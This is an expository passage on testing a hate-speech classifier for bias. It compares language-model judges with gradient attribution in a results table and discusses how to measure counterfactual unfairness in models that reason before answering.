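In their hate speech study, Wang and colleagues tested whether language models could spot biased predictions. They used Qwen3-4B, which had made the predictions, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. In one test, the model judged whether each of 4,000 predictions relied on bias or stereotypes. In another, it picked the five or ten words that best explained the prediction, and the researchers flagged the prediction if any of these were group terms. They compared both tests with a method that flagged the half of the predictions with the highest gradient scores.

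| Judge and test | Flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, others | Share of all unfairness in flagged predictions | Fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 | under 0.1% | undefined |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-4B, ten words | 2,176 | 2.93 | 1.56 | 73% | 0.070 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% | 0.051 |
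| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten words | 2,729 | 2.88 | 1.74 | 78% | 0.063 |
| Gradient, upper half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% | 0.194 |

Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no judgements were misleading, because the predictions it flagged were far less unfair than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, as the 10% of predictions it flagged contained 17% of the unfairness. A judge that flags few predictions cannot reach a high correlation, so GPT-OSS-120B's correlation of 0.051, though lower than that of Qwen3-4B's word choices, does not show that it is worse at finding unfairness. A fairer comparison with the gradient would use only the 399 predictions with the highest gradient scores.

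The word choices are easier to compare with the gradient because they flagged about as many predictions. For both judges, lists of five words worked better than lists of ten, relative to the number of predictions flagged, probably because a longer list is more likely to include a group term by chance. All of these results were well below the gradient's 98%.

Part of the problem is that individual unfairness depends on how the classifier would respond to another version of the comment, and a judge who sees only one version has to guess. A judge may also reasonably call a prediction stereotyped when a swap would not change it, for instance if the classifier treats two religions equally badly. When the judge's verdict and the swap result differ, a person should read some of the disputed comments before deciding which is wrong.

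High agreement between judges is not enough to validate them. In the study by Rajwal and colleagues, a language model judging the reasoning reached an F1 of 0.84, but the reference labels came from another language model, which may make the same mistakes.

### Models that reason before answering

Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models and step-by-step prompts. They found that attribution methods attributed such predictions mostly to the intermediate steps rather than the original text. Their results for input attribution therefore may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

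When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a group term can affect the answer through that reasoning. Suppose that swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" in a comment and letting the model reason again changes the probability of "toxic" by 20 percentage points on average. If the same swap changes it by only 2 points when the original reasoning is kept, most of the effect passes through the written steps. An attribution score for "Muslim" that treats those steps as fixed would mainly reflect the 2-point change and make the model look almost unbiased. The tester should therefore let the model reason again after every swap, and run each version several times because the reasoning can vary even when the comment stays the same.
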